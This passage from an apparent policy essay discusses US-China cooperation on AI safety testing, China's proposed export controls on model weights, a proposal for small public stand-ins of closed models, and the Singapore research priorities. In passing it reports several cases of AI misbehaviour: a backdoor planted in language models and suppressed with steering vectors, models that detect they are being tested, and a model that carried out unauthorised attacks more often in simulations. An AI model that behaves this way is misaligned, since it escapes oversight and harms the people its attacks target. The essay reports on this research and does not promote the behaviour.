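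This decision does not affect the technical argument, because anyone can still download and test the models. It probably changed little for Moonshot either, since the programme was voluntary. But it removed an obvious reason for American and Chinese officials to discuss test methods. It also conflicted with the position of Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

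MacCarthy had proposed the opposite policy three weeks earlier. Under his proposal, the United States would require cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed safety tests before hosting them. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate with testers. The rule would not cover copies that people shared by other means, but it would affect the places where most businesses look for a model.

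### Whether China's best models will stay open

This kind of common ground also depends on Beijing. Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to China's top AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July 2026 (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the talks covered both open and closed models, but that any limits might apply only to future releases.

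About a week later Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and the next day Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautioned against treating this as a final decision. Xi had also asked for security and control in the same speech, and Beijing had not decided how to balance them with openness.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on the weights and private know-how of advanced models. A developer would need a licence if its model had at least two trillion weights, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the size threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the training threshold.

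China's planned AI export controls fall short of MacCarthy's expectation that the best models would have to be closed. The controls would not apply to weights that are already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans automatic licences for open-source exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the government also plans automatic licences for research and development with foreign partners, which could make a joint laboratory easier to run.

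It is unclear how much freedom automatic licences would give. Colville asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether they will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the releases but is not doing so now. The controls were still a proposal on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), though companies already had to register exports of listed technologies.

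A joint laboratory can rely on the models already published. It is less certain that future models will be published, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion weights, far above the threshold. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and no one replaced them, open models would fall another month behind closed ones every month.

The controls would also cover important checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Researchers could use these to find out when a fault first appeared. But Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover services offered through an interface. Foreign testers could therefore still query a closed Chinese model if its developer let them.

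Some Americans may object to the choice of models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that Beijing gains influence when other countries build on Chinese weights, as Singapore did for its flagship model, Sea-Lion. It also reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, and suggests that a body able to spread these models could also ration them. A laboratory that studied only Chinese models might seem to be providing free quality control for them. It could answer this objection by also studying American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4.

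### Small stand-ins for closed models

A fault in Kimi K3 may not exist in Claude, which a different company trained on different data. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore propose a law requiring each frontier developer to publish a small relative of its closed model within one to three months of the closed model's release. The developer would train this stand-in with the same data and training goals, then train it further on the large model's answers. The stand-in would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights as the large model, or 14 to 140 billion for a closed model the size of Kimi K3.

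All four authors work at the company Martian. They estimate that a stand-in with eight billion weights would cost $92,759, most of it for 5,700 hours of chip time to train the model from scratch. This looks too low if the stand-in has to learn from the same data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so an H100 at its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second could process only about 430 billion tokens in that time. Large models now train on many trillions. Training on 15 trillion tokens would cost closer to $2.5 million, which is still only about 3 per cent of the $78 million that RAND gives for GPT-4.

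Their case rests on evidence that safety methods carry over from small models to larger ones. Much of that evidence concerns steering vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that go with a certain behaviour. Researchers find such a pattern, then add or subtract it while the model runs to strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

In one experiment the proposal cites, researchers planted a backdoor that made models misbehave almost every time they saw a trigger. The researchers translated a vector from a model with half a billion weights for use in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion, where it cut the rate to below 5 per cent. One of the researchers also co-wrote the proposal. A different group moved seven steering vectors from models with one billion and three billion weights to a model with eight billion, where they worked as well as vectors made for that model.

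These results are encouraging, but the largest step was from one billion weights to eight billion, while the proposed rule would allow a closed model 20 to 200 times as large as its stand-in. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that frontier models may behave in ways small ones do not, and that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage. A small model would probably also be too weak for the long hacking tasks behind the incidents of 2026.

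Translating a steering vector also requires numbers from inside both models, so outsiders could discover a remedy on the stand-in, but only the developer could apply it to the original. A developer might also remove embarrassing faults from the stand-in before publishing it. The proposal provides for audits by national institutes, but an auditor could hardly detect such changes without examining the closed model.

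Developers would also object, because the rule would make them distil their best model and give the result to everyone, including the companies they accuse of copying. The authors reply that a stand-in would be too weak to compete with the original. That is more convincing if the stand-in is 0.5 per cent of the original's size than if it is 5 per cent. Even so, stand-ins could be useful for developing interpretability tools.

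### What the Singapore meetings agreed

Scientists from both countries have at least agreed on what to study. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and commented on drafts of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They came from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society. The paper divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

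People from 13 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026. They added a fourth subject, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to stop people retraining open-weight models to cause harm. They also want developers to share reports of serious incidents. They cite Boeing and Airbus, competitors that work together on aviation safety, as a precedent for such cooperation.

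The 2026 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Chinese side. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, leading figures in CnAISDA, sat on the steering committee with Bengio and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. The contributor list includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, which publish many of the best open-weight models. It includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI.

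The companies' employees contributed as individuals, and the document does not commit their employers to anything. It covers technical research, not policy. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this is "coordination", in which people agree on goals and pursue them separately, rather than "collaboration", in which they do the work together, as the American and British institutes did in their joint tests. The Singapore meetings produced a research agenda that a joint laboratory could adopt, but did not provide chips, a budget or staff to carry it out.

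### How far the findings apply to closed models

The scientists who met in Singapore in 2026 put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. The gap can be smaller on a particular task. Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for one kind of programming within a day of Kimi K3's release. The gap looks larger when measured by training compute. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese training runs, a fifth of the 10²⁶ that Colville gives for GPT-6 Astra.

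Even three months between models can make a large difference. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, about three months apart, and Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more than four times as often in the UK institute's simulations. Someone who had studied only Sol would have badly underestimated how often Astra would carry out such attacks.

Findings about test methods should carry over to closed models better than findings about how dangerous a particular model is. If a joint team showed that a standard hacking test missed half of what Kimi K3 could do after retraining, testers of closed models would have good reason to distrust that test. But a finding that Kimi K3 could not help anyone make a biological weapon would not show that the next version of Claude was safe. It would also provide no evidence about how well Anthropic filters requests or monitors the models its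 own staff use.

Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake. If a joint team found that people could easily retrain one to help with an attack, both governments would learn of a danger they already faced. Testing closed models could give them an earlier warning, since an open-weight model will probably have similar abilities within a year. A body that never tested closed models would have to rely on others for that warning.
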